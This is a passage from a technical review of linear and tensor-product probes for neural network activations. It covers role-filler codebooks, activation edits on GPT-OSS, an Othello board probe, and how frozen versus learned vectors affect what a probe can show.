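The three-letter example from earlier shows why this should work. The code for Q, M, Z had the rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The pair "Z, third" contributed (0, 1, 1) to both rows, and "Q, third" would contribute (0, 1, 1) to the top row and nothing to the bottom. Subtracting the contribution of "Z, third" and adding that of "Q, third" gives (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which is the code for Q, M, Q. In a real network, h comes from the network and only the correction comes from the probe, so the edit succeeds only if the network's own vectors add in the same way.

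McCoy and colleagues report near-perfect results for these edits on the letter networks that store a list in one vector. Editing GPT-OSS takes more work because every later token may contain information about the original word. Replacing "spy" with "astronaut" means editing the vectors at "spy" and at each token after it, in all layers. The researchers tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and GPT-OSS gave the answer appropriate to the edited input in 90.3% of cases on average.

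Some edits changed a filler. With the input −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits kept the filler but changed its role, so that GPT-OSS treated "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. When the task was to change a sentence's tense, moving an adjective this way worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time.

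Editing only the affected token worked nearly as well when the filler changed, but much less well when the role changed. McCoy and colleagues infer that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at one token and spreads structural information across several.

They also checked whether the role edits merely changed a word's position in the sentence. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same change of place moves it from the object to the phrase modifying the object. If only word order mattered, the vectors for one edit would work equally well for the other. On the change-of-tense task, each edit succeeded every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The difference was smaller for sentences with relative clauses,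 where the mismatched edits still worked 39% and 61% of the time in the worst case, so word order probably accounts for part of the effect there.

This is much stronger evidence than a good reconstruction, because GPT-OSS has to respond correctly to a change that the researchers specified in advance. It supports the claim that the pairs make separate, additive contributions and that the model's answers depend on them. But "spy as subject" and "spy as object" could still have nothing in common, since a table with an unrelated vector for every pair would allow the same subtraction and addition. McCoy and colleagues therefore test for shared parts using pairs that the probe wasn't trained on.

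They claim only that the equation describes the structure of the vectors a network ends up with, not that the network computes the tensor product of a filler and a role. They compare this to a biologist describing a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow. Any role scheme that closely reproduces the activations is enough for their argument, so they do not try to identify which particular TPR a network uses.

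### Squares and colors in Othello

The probe that Lee and colleagues built for Othello works in the other direction, mapping activations to structure. They apply it to an eight-layer transformer trained on the move lists of 20 million games. The transformer predicts which moves are legal next. It is never given the board, yet ordinary linear probes can decode the state of every square from its activations. Each square is empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent. Lee and colleagues call these three states colors.

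With 64 squares and three colors, the ordinary approach needs 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues instead learn one vector for each square, one for each color, and a linear map. Both kinds of probe reach 99% accuracy at layer 7:

| Trained numbers | Ordinary linear probes | Probe with shared vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Square vectors | none | 64 × 52 = 3,328 |
| Color vectors | none | 3 × 2 = 6 |
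| Directions or map | 192 × 512 = 98,304 | 52 × 2 × 512 = 53,248 |
| Total | 98,304 | 56,582 |

The shared vectors bring the total parameter count down to just over 57.5% of the linear probes' count. Most of this reduction is possible because a choice among three colors needs only two directions per square, since subtracting one of the three directions from all of them leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues rely on this fact when they give each color vector just two numbers. Linear probes with two directions per square would need 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the new probe has 86% as many.

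Lee and colleagues also asked whether any compression of the linear probes would work as well, so they tried singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix with fewer numbers. At about the same size as their probe, the compressed version reached only 85% accuracy, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. They conclude that the split into squares and colors captures something beyond low rank.

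The comparison somewhat favors the new probe. The linear probes were compressed after training, whereas the new probe learned under its size limit from the start. The compressed version also had to build all 192 directions from 80 basic ones, while the new probe has 52 × 2 = 104. A linear probe trained at rank 104 would be a fairer comparison, though it would be larger.

The researchers tested whether the network uses the information the probe decodes by changing the color of an occupied square, or emptying it, and checking whether the predicted moves matched the new board. They took the outer product of the square's vector with the difference between the new and old color vectors. They then used the pseudo-inverse of the map to convert this product into a change in the activations, which they applied at every layer. Across 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrongly predicted moves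 was close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once.

They tried scaling factors from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test position, so this result is closer to a best case than to what a single fixed factor would achieve. Adding the ordinary linear directions also brought the errors close to zero. The interventions confirm that the network relies on these directions, but they give no reason to prefer shared square and color vectors over 192 separate ones.

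Lee and colleagues say the linear directions can be factored into squares and colors, and they find that the learned square vectors partly reflect the layout of the board. They do not claim that the network computes tensor products, or that the probe has uncovered separate components for squares and colors in the network. They also acknowledge that the researcher has to know in advance what structure to look for.

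### Several linear probes from one codebook

If a single codebook describes a network well, it should be possible to derive other tools from it. Zhang and McCoy do this with sentences of the form "the carpenter will see the magician", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained reconstruction probes on three sentence embedding models and three language models, using the final period's vector for the language models. The fit was closer for the embedding models, with R² between 0.90 and 0.94, than for the language models, with R² between 0.64 and 0.74. They suggest the difference arises because nothing in a language model's training requires the period's vector to summarize the sentence.

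They then built linear probes for the subject, verb and object with the method described earlier, so all three share one table of filler vectors.

| Model | R² of the reconstruction | Role | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.94 | subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| | | object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.92 | subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
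| | | object | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.71 | subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| | | object | 99.9% | 98.3% |

Guessing among 77 nouns would succeed about 1% of the time, so even the worst constructed probe does well. But R² is a poor guide to which probes do best. ModernBERT has the highest R² in the table and the worst constructed probes. The 29% of the variation that the reconstruction misses for Qwen3-8B evidently has little to do with who did what to whom.

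In the recurrent networks that handled lists of numbers, the constructed probes also tended to be inaccurate where the trained ones were. For one network that reversed lists, the trained probe identified the first number 58.7% of the time and the constructed probe 57.3%. With reconstructions from the same codebook, that network still reversed almost every list correctly. The codebook evidently captured information that neither linear probe could extract.

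Zhang and McCoy also used the codebook to imitate activation patching, an experiment in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They calculated the activation to insert from the difference between two subjects' pair vectors, so they needed only one of the two runs. Across layers and token positions in three language models, the effects of the calculated and real patches had a correlation of at least 0.9998.

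They suggest, based on the constructed probes, that linear probes for different roles may use shared filler vectors in the network. This would be important because shared parts distinguish a role–filler code from a list of unrelated pairs. But their codebooks have too many dimensions to test it. The 82 fillers have vectors of at least 128 dimensions, and the three roles have vectors of four. All the vectors can therefore be linearly independent, and W can map "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" to unrelated places. The inverse of W would still bring both back to the same entry for "doctor", so the constructed probes could be just as accurate even if the network's own vectors for the two had nothing in common.

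## When fixing the vectors limits what a probe can fit

Whether frozen vectors limit a probe depends mostly on how many dimensions they have. No published paper appears to work this out in general, so most of the argument below comes from the probe equations given earlier, with published results as checks. It assumes a linear map that training can set freely, with no penalty on the size of its weights.

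### Full-dimensional codebooks

In the simplest codebook, each role vector and each filler vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The outer product for a pair is then a table with a single 1, and the matching column of W is the pair vector. Training can set that column to anything. McCoy and colleagues note that if the vectors in their own probe are long enough, W can become an arbitrary list of vectors, one for each pair.

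If another codebook has linearly independent role vectors and linearly independent filler vectors, their outer products are also linearly independent, so some matrix T maps them to the original outer products. A probe that uses WT with the new codebook therefore has the same pair vectors as one that uses W with the original. Random vectors with normally distributed entries are linearly independent with probability 1, provided there are no more vectors than dimensions.

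So in a full-dimensional codebook, frozen and learned vectors have the same best fit. The frozen version is easier to train, because finding W is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution. The elementwise product works much the same way, but the code needs at least as many entries as there are pairs. Six positions and 26 letters make 156 pairs, and random codes with 4,096 entries for these pairs will almost certainly be linearly independent.

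Such a probe tests only the restriction described earlier, that each pair adds the same vector wherever it occurs. This restriction applies whatever role and filler vectors are used, so if a network violates it, the probe will fit badly under that role scheme even when the vectors are learned. A network can satisfy the restriction even if its vectors for "Q, first" and "Q, second" have nothing in common.

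An experiment by McCoy and colleagues supports this. They built an encoder that gave every pair its own random vector and added the vectors up, and they left it untrained so that no shared structure could develop. Their probe still reconstructed the encoder's output well on lists made of pairs that were in the probe's training data.

The Othello probe gives a second check, from the reading direction. Lee and colleagues show that when their probe has 64 numbers for each square and two for each color, it only rewrites the ordinary linear probes in another form. The directions they derived from it matched the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. They also tried representing each square by its row and column, with eight numbers for each. Because 8 × 8 is still 64, this probe can also treat every square separately, so it doesn't test a stronger hypothesis. It has 65,670 trained numbers,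 which is the 65,536 needed for two free directions per square plus 134 for the codebook.

In that probe, the learned row vectors were nearly perpendicular and of equal length. Training therefore produced roughly the codebook a researcher could have fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues caution that the vectors aren't unique, since the map can undo a change in any of them.

Published codebooks fall on both sides of the line:

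| Probe | Roles | Numbers per role | Fillers | Numbers per filler | Full-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and McCoy, sentences | 3 | 4 | 82 | 128 or 256 | yes |
| McCoy and colleagues, simple sentences | 3 | 100 | 96 | 100 | yes |
| McCoy and colleagues, noun lists, two-sided roles | 12 | 100 | 300 | 300 | yes |
| McCoy and colleagues, noun lists, preceding word as role | 301 | 100 | 300 | 300 | no |
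| McCoy and colleagues, letter lists, two-sided roles | 21 | 20 | 26 | 20 | no |
| McCoy and colleagues, letter lists, neighbor roles | 729 | 20 | 26 | 20 | no |
| Lee and colleagues, Othello | 64 | 52 | 3 | 2 | no |

Zhang and McCoy gave their role vectors more dimensions than there were roles so that unbinding would be exact, and their filler vectors were also long enough. Frozen random vectors of the same lengths should therefore have fitted as well as the learned ones, apart from differences in training. They also had plenty of data to fit a separate vector for each role-filler pair, since each noun was the subject of about 300 training sentences.

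The equivalence covers only the pairs that occur in training. Even for those pairs, a penalty on the size of the vectors or the map can break it, because some ways of writing the same pair vectors incur a smaller penalty than others. Stopping training early can have a similar effect.

### Compressed codebooks

If there are more roles than dimensions, some role vectors must be weighted sums of others, and the pair vectors for each filler must be related by the same weights. Training can adjust these weights when the role vectors are learned, whereas random role vectors leave them to chance.

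In the earlier example, the frozen role vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the network's three vectors were (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), with a total squared length of 10. A linear map from the frozen vectors can only produce triples in which the third vector is the sum of the first two. The closest such triple is (1, ⅓), (0, 4⁄3) and (1, 5⁄3), and its total squared distance from the network's vectors is 10⁄3. The probe therefore captures two thirds of the squared length, the same as the ratio of dimensions to roles.

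The match is a coincidence in this one case, but it holds on average. Take one entry of the activation vector, and write its value in every pair vector as a table V, with a row for each role and a column for each filler. The probe can only produce tables of the form

R A Fᵀ

where the rows of R are the role vectors, the rows of F are the filler vectors, and A comes from the map. With R and F frozen, the best fit is P V P′. Here P projects onto the space spanned by the columns of R, and P′ does the same for F. A projection onto a random d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space keeps, on average, d/n of the squared length of any vector. The two projections are independent, so the expected share of V that survives is

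(d_r / n_r) × (d_f / n_f)

where n_r and n_f are the numbers of roles and fillers, and d_r and d_f are the lengths of their vectors. If the pairs occur independently and equally often, this is also the expected share of the variance in the activations that the probe can explain. (If a vector is longer than it needs to be, its ratio counts as 1.)

With 6 roles in 3 dimensions and 20 fillers in 10, a frozen random codebook keeps an average of ½ × ½ = 25%. Zhang and McCoy's number lists have this many roles and fillers, with the token at each of six positions drawn independently and uniformly from 20. For these lists, the figure rises slightly to 26%. Every position always holds exactly one token, so the constant b can absorb the average token at each position, which leaves 19 dimensions to account for instead of 20.

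A learned codebook of the same size could explain anything up to 100%, depending on the network:

| How the network builds its pair vectors | Full-dimensional, frozen or learned | Compressed, frozen | Compressed, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| from roles with 3 numbers and fillers with 10 | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| a separate random vector for each pair | 100% | 25% | about 30% |

The 30% is a rough estimate for activation vectors with 256 entries. Training can still search for the subspaces that capture the most, but when the pair vectors share no parts, no subspace captures much more than the others.

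Only the last column distinguishes the two networks. This contradicts the usual view that frozen vectors make a test stricter. A full-dimensional frozen codebook fits any network whose pairs add, and in this example its pair vectors contain 120 × 256 = 30,720 free numbers. The compressed learned probe has 7,898, including its codebook, and it fits well only if the network's roles and fillers share parts. A compressed frozen codebook is even stricter, but it is useless as a test because it fits nearly every network poorly, including ones with exactly the structure the researcher was looking for.

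A frozen compressed codebook would make sense if it encoded a hypothesis about how the roles are related. A researcher who expected "second" to lie halfway between "first" and "third" could build that relation into the role vectors before fitting the probe, and a good fit would then support it. Neither random nor learned vectors let the researcher specify such a relation in advance.

Compression also complicates comparisons between role schemes. In the letter networks that McCoy and colleagues studied, neighbor roles did worse than two-sided roles despite having far more role vectors, but each role vector had 20 numbers in both schemes. By the formula, a frozen codebook of 20-number vectors would keep about 73% with the 21 two-sided roles and about 2% with the 729 neighbor roles. Learning the vectors makes up for some of this loss, but probably not all.

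Their noun lists have the same problem. The two-sided probe was full-dimensional, while the probe with the preceding word as the role had 301 roles in only 100 dimensions. Longer vectors might not have made that scheme work, because it has about 90,000 possible pairs, and each would appear only four or five times on average in 100,000 training lists of three to five nouns. Still, a fairer comparison would vary the length of the role vectors separately for each scheme.

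The formula predicts only the loss of variance. As the substitution tests showed, a network's outputs may hardly change.

### Learned targets can collapse

A reconstruction probe always has a fixed target, the activation vector. When a reading probe predicts codes, its target depends on the codebook, so learning the codebook changes what the probe has to predict.

With frozen vectors, this kind of probe turns out to be simpler than it looks. Least squares is linear in its targets. If the map is linear and the target is a sum of pair codes, the best prediction is therefore

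M(h) = Σ p(r, f) × (r ⊗ f)

where the sum runs over all possible pairs and p(r, f) is the prediction an ordinary linear regression would make for whether that pair is present. The codebook does not affect these predictions. With a full-dimensional codebook, the researcher can recover every one of them exactly. A compressed one adds interference between pairs when the researcher reads the code back. Either way, the probe is a set of separate linear regressions in another notation. (This doesn't carry over exactly to the Hyperdimensional Probe, which has a nonlinear map and keeps only the signs of the summed code.)

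If training can also change the codes, it can trivially bring the squared error to zero by setting every role vector, every filler vector and the map to zero. Training can approach this solution gradually. Halving all the role and filler vectors makes every code a quarter as large, and if the map shrinks to match, the squared error falls to a sixteenth of its previous value. The error keeps falling as the vectors shrink, even though the probe has learned nothing.

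Requiring every vector to have length 1 rules out zero vectors, but all the roles can still share one vector and all the fillers another. Every list of the same length then has the same code, which the probe can predict without using the activations.

The researcher therefore also has to keep the vectors apart, for example by requiring the role vectors to be perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and the same for the fillers. In a full-dimensional codebook, learning the vectors under this constraint has no advantage over fixing them, because any two such codebooks differ only by rotations and reflections, which the map can undo without changing the error.

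A natural choice for a compressed codebook is whitening, which requires the code's entries to have variance 1 and be uncorrelated across the data. Each entry's prediction error is then 1 minus its R², so training reduces the error by making the code represent whatever is easiest to predict.

For example, a code might have room for one number but two uncorrelated features to encode, which the activations predict with R² values of 0.95 and 0.30. A frozen code that mixes the features equally would have an R² of about 0.63, assuming the two prediction errors are uncorrelated. A learned code would hold only the first feature and score 0.95. It scores higher because it drops the feature that the network represents poorly, which may be the one the researcher wanted to know about. Requiring codes to be built from roles and fillers limits this kind of selection, but training still favors it.

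Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring pairs. Their probe computes a score for each of the three colors on each square, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct color. The target is now the actual color, which training can't change. If all the vectors were zero, each color would have probability ⅓ and the loss would be ln 3, or about 1.10, per square. If the player's pieces and the opponent's shared one vector, the probe couldn't tell them apart. With both equally common, the loss would average at least ln 2, or about 0.69, per occupied square.

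The loss also sets a minimum number of dimensions for the color vectors. With only one dimension, the middle color's score always lies between the other two, so the probe can never choose it outright. Lee and colleagues found that high accuracy required at least two dimensions.

So the case for freezing the vectors is strongest when a reading probe has to predict whole codes by squared error. Learning them doesn't create this problem with cross-entropy over pairs or in a reconstruction probe.

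### The low-rank comparison on Othello

The Othello probe that Lee and colleagues analyze most closely has 52 numbers for each of 64 squares, so it is compressed and could in principle support a claim about shared parts. The figures from their comparison with singular value decomposition (SVD), along with two runs that they do not report, are:

| Probe | Rank | Trained at this rank | Numbers | Accuracy |
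|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes cut down by SVD | 80 | no | 56,320 | 85% |
| Linear probes cut down by SVD | 120 | no | 84,480 | 99% |
| Learned square and color vectors | up to 104 | yes | 56,582 | 99% |
| Linear probes trained at low rank | 104 | yes | 73,216 | not reported |
| Frozen random square vectors | up to 104 | yes | 53,254 trained | not reported |

At most 128 dimensions, two per square, affect accuracy. The SVD version at rank 80 therefore drops over a third of them, while the learned probe can keep 104. The learned probe needs fewer parameters entirely because of its codebook, the square and color vectors, which uses 3,334 numbers to combine the 104 basic directions into 192. A general matrix of rank 104 needs 19,968 numbers to do the same.

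SVD also doesn't take accuracy into account. It finds the closest matrix of a given rank, counting all entries of the activation vector equally. If some entries vary much more than others, small errors in their weights can change many predictions.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap rank alone could explain. Suppose the squares were independent, the three colors were equally common, and the activations recorded each square's color along two directions of its own, all perpendicular and equally strong. That makes 128 directions in total. A probe restricted to a random subspace of k dimensions would keep a share p = k/128 of each square's signal, on average, and would pick up interference from the other squares. The ratio of signal to interference is

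√(p / (1 − p))

which is 1.3 at rank 80 and 2.1 at rank 104. Treating the interference as normally distributed noise, the correct color would have the highest score about 90% of the time at rank 80. With frozen random square vectors of 52 numbers, it would do so about 98% of the time. Real Othello positions violate all of these assumptions, but the two estimates are not far from the reported 85% and 99%. The gap may therefore have little to do with how the network represents squares and colors.

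One of the paper's baselines supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with synthetic ones, drawing a random vector for each square–color pair and adding up the 64 vectors for each board. These pair vectors have no shared parts, yet a probe with learned square and color vectors still reached 99% accuracy. So 99% accuracy alone is not enough to show that the network's directions are built from squares and colors. Lee and colleagues used the baseline mainly to test how the learned square vectors are arranged, which is a separate question from accuracy.

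A run with frozen random square vectors would test whether learning them matters. It would keep the map, loss and rank limit the same and change only the relations among squares that the codebook imposes. An accuracy near 99% would mean that almost any 52-number codebook would work. If accuracy fell well below that, the learned vectors must reflect relations present in the activations or the board positions. Repeating the run on the synthetic activations would help separate those two explanations.

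With 52 numbers per square, the difference might be too small to see. Shorter vectors would make a better test. By the same rough calculation, frozen vectors with 32 numbers would get about 82% right, leaving much more room for learned ones to do better.

Lee and colleagues report no such run, and nobody else appears to have published one. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) comes closest. It tests whether a linear probe can read role information from what it calls a model's workspace, and as a control it projects the activations onto a random subspace of the same rank. This control randomizes which part of the activations the probe receives, so it doesn't show what a random codebook would do.

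## Whether the geometry of learned vectors comes from the model

Researchers who learn a codebook often study its vectors afterward. If neighboring squares of a board have similar vectors, for example, the network may represent the board's layout. But many codebooks make exactly the same predictions, and the similarities between their vectors can be completely different.

### One probe, many codebooks

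Suppose a reading probe has two roles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one number per filler, so the map's output has two entries. If the map outputs (3, 5) for some activation vector, the scores for the two roles are 3 and 5.

We can now replace the second role vector with (1, 1) and change the map so that it subtracts the first entry of its output from the second. The map then outputs (3, 2). The score for the first role is still 3, and the score for the second is still 3 + 2 = 5. For every activation vector, the second score adds back the entry that the map subtracted, so no prediction changes. But the cosine between the role vectors rises from 0 to 0.71.

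In general, any invertible matrix A can multiply the role vectors if the map's output is multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose:

(A r)ᵀ (A⁻ᵀ M(h)) f = rᵀ M(h) f

The same is true of filler vectors, and in a reconstruction probe W absorbs the change. When the role vectors are linearly independent, A can turn them into any other linearly independent set of the same size, so the cosines between role vectors carry no information about the fit.

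A compressed codebook has less freedom, because A cannot change the linear relations among its vectors. If "second" lies halfway between "first" and "third", it still does after any change of coordinates. In the compressed Othello probe that Lee and colleagues study, the 64 square vectors have 52 numbers each, or 3,328 in total. A has 52 × 52 = 2,704 entries, which leaves only 624 degrees of freedom that the choice of coordinates can't alter.

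The cosines can therefore still change greatly with the choice of coordinates. For any such codebook, some choice of coordinates makes the 52 columns of the table of square vectors perpendicular to one another and gives each a length of 1. If the squares' vectors are then about equally long, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.06, however similar they were before.

### What initialization and weight decay select

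Training still returns one particular codebook. The prediction error is the same in all these coordinate systems, so it doesn't determine which one training returns, and the result depends partly on the random starting values. Weight decay, an L2 penalty on the squared size of the trained numbers, favors some coordinate systems over others.

In the two-role example, each score is the dot product of the activations with some direction. Suppose these two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. With role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared entries of the role vectors add up to 2, as do those of the map, for a total of 4. With (1, 0) and (1, 1), each sum is 3 and the total is 6, so the penalty is smaller for the first pair.

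If the directions are not perpendicular, the penalty favors role vectors that reflect their similarity, but in a weakened form. Let R have the role vectors as its rows and D the corresponding directions. For fillers with one number, the smallest penalty gives

R Rᵀ ∝ (D Dᵀ)^½

so the dot products between role vectors are proportional to the matrix square root of those between directions. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 get role vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Other rules for choosing coordinates give other answers, with the same predictions each time:

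| Rule that fixes the coordinates | Cosine between directions | Cosine between role vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Role vectors must be perpendicular | 0.8 | 0 |
| L2 penalty on role vectors and map | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rows of the map must be perpendicular and have length 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An L2 penalty still leaves rotations and reflections free. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows this for networks that compress their input with one linear map and reconstruct it with another. Without a penalty, any invertible change of coordinates leaves the loss unchanged, but with an L2 penalty on each map, only rotations and reflections do. These preserve lengths and cosines but not individual entries, so a single entry in a role vector has no meaning of its own. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) penalizes each coordinate by a different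 amount, which leaves only reflections free at the best solutions.

The geometry also depends on what the penalty applies to. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommendation models that learn one vector per user and one per item. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two tables of vectors, each coordinate can be rescaled freely without changing the recommendations. In the extreme case, every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Penalizing the tables separately makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity. A probe with a penalty only on its pair vectors would allow the same free rescaling.

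Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that training with vectors of length 1 removes the ambiguity, but this isn't enough for a probe. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can become (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which also have length 1. Bouhsine's proof covers only rescaling each coordinate separately, and even then it can fail for a small set of vectors. For example, stretching one axis and shrinking the other can turn (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). All four have length 1, but the cosine between the two vectors changes from 0 to 0.5.

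The Othello probe's training may have been too short for weight decay to determine the learned coordinates, so they could still depend partly on the random initialization. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.01, and trained for one pass through 295,699 examples in batches of 128, or about 2,310 steps. With plain gradient descent or the AdamW optimizer, at a constant learning rate, weight decay shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per step. Over the whole run, it would remove only about 21% of a starting value that nothing else changed.

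### The layout of the board in the Othello probe

Lee and colleagues tested in two ways whether their 52-number vectors for the squares reflect the layout of the board. First, for each square, they retrieved the squares with the nearest vectors, taking as many as the square has neighbors on the board (three for a corner, five for an edge and eight elsewhere). About 60% of the retrieved squares were true board neighbors, compared with about 11% expected from random retrieval. Most of the rest shared a row, column or diagonal with the original square.

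The second test grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart the squares were, then predicted each pair's cosine from its group's average. These averages explained 54% of the variance in the cosines.

They trained two control probes. One used real board positions but replaced the network's activations with the random codes described earlier, in which every square–color pair has an unrelated vector. The other used boards whose squares had independent random colors. Most such boards could never arise in a game, so the network could not have produced activations for them, and their codes were presumably synthetic too.

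| Probe trained on | Possible sources of board layout | Variance explained by row and column gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Othello network's activations | network, board positions, probe | 0.54 |
| Random codes of real boards | board positions, probe | 0.24 |
| Randomly colored boards | probe | 0.03 |

The random-board control removes both the correlations between squares and anything the network contributes. Its result of 0.03 is about what noise would give, because fitting 63 group averages to 2,016 unrelated numbers explains about 3% of their variance by chance. So the form of the probe alone evidently doesn't produce the layout of the board.

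The random-code control removes only the network's contribution, so its 0.24 must come mainly from the positions themselves. Othello pieces form connected groups, and a move flips pieces along a line, so the state of one square helps predict the states of others nearby. A reading probe can use this even if the squares' codes are unrelated. So almost half of the real network's figure could have arisen without any board layout in its activations.

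The remaining 0.30 doesn't necessarily come from the network, because the two inputs also differ in other ways. The synthetic codes contain only 64 random vectors. Real activations also contain information about the next move, and the network may represent some squares more strongly than others. A compressed probe could respond to either difference.

Neither control removes the dependence on coordinates. If all three probes used the same training settings, the comparison is at least fair, and a gap this large probably reflects something in the activations. But Lee and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds or penalties, so it's unclear how much the three figures would vary. The fit doesn't guarantee their order either. The square vectors have 52 dimensions and would need 64 to be linearly independent, which is close enough that a researcher could choose coordinates for the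 random-code probe in which its vectors follow the board fairly closely, without changing any of its predictions.

### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

A more reliable study would measure something that all equivalent codebooks share. Pair vectors are the obvious choice, because the differences between equivalent codebooks' role and filler vectors cancel out once the map is applied.

| Quantity | After any invertible change | After a rotation or reflection |
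|---|---|---|
| Predictions | same | same |
| Pair vectors and the distances between them | same | same |
| Linear readouts, meaning the direction that gives each pair's score | same | same |
| Linear relations among role vectors | same | same |
| Cosines between role vectors | can change | same |
| Individual entries of a role vector | can change | can change |
| Othello edits built from a square vector | can change | same |

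In a reading probe, the pair vector is the linear readout. Lee and colleagues calculated these readouts from a compressed probe with 56 numbers per square, and the readouts still had high cosine similarity with the directions of separately trained linear probes. This agreement is stronger evidence that the geometry comes from the model than a pattern in the square vectors is, because the linear probes have no codebook.

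The readouts that Zhang and McCoy construct from reconstruction probes are less reliable. The last step is to take the dot product of a recovered filler vector with every filler vector in the codebook, and these dot products change if new coordinates stretch some directions more than others. Comparing the pair vectors with the activations would avoid this problem.

The last row of the table affects the Othello interventions, which use the pseudo-inverse of the map to turn an edited code into a change in the activations. Suppose a network has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the map copies them. With square vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), an edit to the first square adds (1, 0) to the activations and changes only that square's score. In the equivalent probe with vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), the map outputs h₁ and h₂ − h₁. The first square's vector is still (1, 0), but adding it to the map's output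 now means raising both activations by 1, so the same edit changes both squares' scores.

The low error rates in the Othello interventions therefore apply to the coordinates that training happened to reach. Edits that add and subtract the pair vectors of a reconstruction probe, like those by McCoy and colleagues, don't depend on which coordinates training reached.

Pair vectors are also ambiguous when every input fills every role exactly once. Adding any vector to all the pair vectors for "subject" and subtracting it from the constant b then doesn't change the probe's predictions. This shift changes the distance between "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object", but not the difference between "doctor as subject" and "lawyer as subject". The three color directions for an Othello square can also shift together, as explained earlier, so Lee and colleagues subtract the average of the three before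 comparing directions.

Researchers can also check differences between fillers in the same role directly against the network. If two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one activation vector from the other should give the difference between the two pair vectors. Zhang and McCoy tested this on the embedding model ModernBERT. For the same change of subject, the differences from separate sentence pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the difference predicted by the probe.

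Those two numbers are consistent. If each measured difference is a shared vector plus unrelated noise, and two of them have a cosine of 0.89, then each should have a cosine of about √0.89 = 0.94 with the shared vector. The probe's prediction is therefore about as close as it would be if the probe had recovered the shared vector exactly.

Distances between pair vectors still depend on the units of the activations. McCoy and colleagues standardize language-model activations before fitting a probe, dividing each entry by its standard deviation, because a few entries can be extremely large without mattering much to the model's behavior. They point out that standardizing doesn't limit what the probe can fit, since a linear map can undo it. But it can change the geometry. For example, the differences (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing by standard deviations of 10 and 1 turns them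 into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. A study of distances should therefore report whether it standardized the activations.

### Studying geometry with a fixed codebook

Since the geometry that matters is in the pair vectors, a researcher can study it without learning the codebook. Suppose that changing a Q to an M moves a network's activations by (2, 0) when the letter is in first position, (1, 1) in second and (0, 2) in third. The researcher freezes three random role vectors with three numbers each, along with linearly independent filler vectors, and trains only the map. Although the frozen role vectors show no pattern, the differences between the pair vectors for M and Q equal these three movements, so the difference for second position still lies halfway between those for first and third.

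This works only with a full-dimensional codebook, because a compressed random codebook imposes its own accidental relations on the pair vectors. In the earlier example with two-number role vectors, the best fit to the same three targets was (1, ⅓), (0, 4⁄3) and (1, 5⁄3). The second vector is far from the midpoint of the other two, which is (1, 1).

The frozen version therefore avoids a choice that the optimizer makes when the codebook is learned. It doesn't produce a compact set of role vectors to plot, but the researcher can make one afterwards from the pair vectors, using a stated rule that others can repeat.

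The simplest test for Othello would use ordinary linear probes, without a codebook. A researcher could take the 64 directions in which these probes separate the player's pieces from the opponent's, calculate their 2,016 cosines and group them by row and column gaps as before. Lee and colleagues apply that analysis only to the learned square vectors. The random-code control would still be necessary, because an ordinary linear probe also uses correlations between squares. A reconstruction probe would reduce this problem because it estimates what each square adds to the activations, and correlations between squares don't bias that estimate if the contributions are additive.

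A pattern in the pair vectors would still describe only one trained network, and another network could do the same task without it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze two-layer linear networks and find that two networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, or different functions with similar representations. One layer can undo a change in the other, which gives these networks much the same freedom as the probe. They also find that networks whose output is robust to noise in their parameters have far less freedom and must use task-specific representations. A pattern in one network could therefore be an accident of its training, but a pattern that recurs across separately trained networks may reflect a computational advantage.

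### Why a good fit does not identify the binding operation

The freedom of the map also hides which operation, if any, a network uses to bind roles to fillers. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, write many binding operations in one form. Each entry of the bound code is a weighted sum of products, with one number from each vector in every product:

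cₖ = Σ Pᵢⱼₖ aᵢ bⱼ

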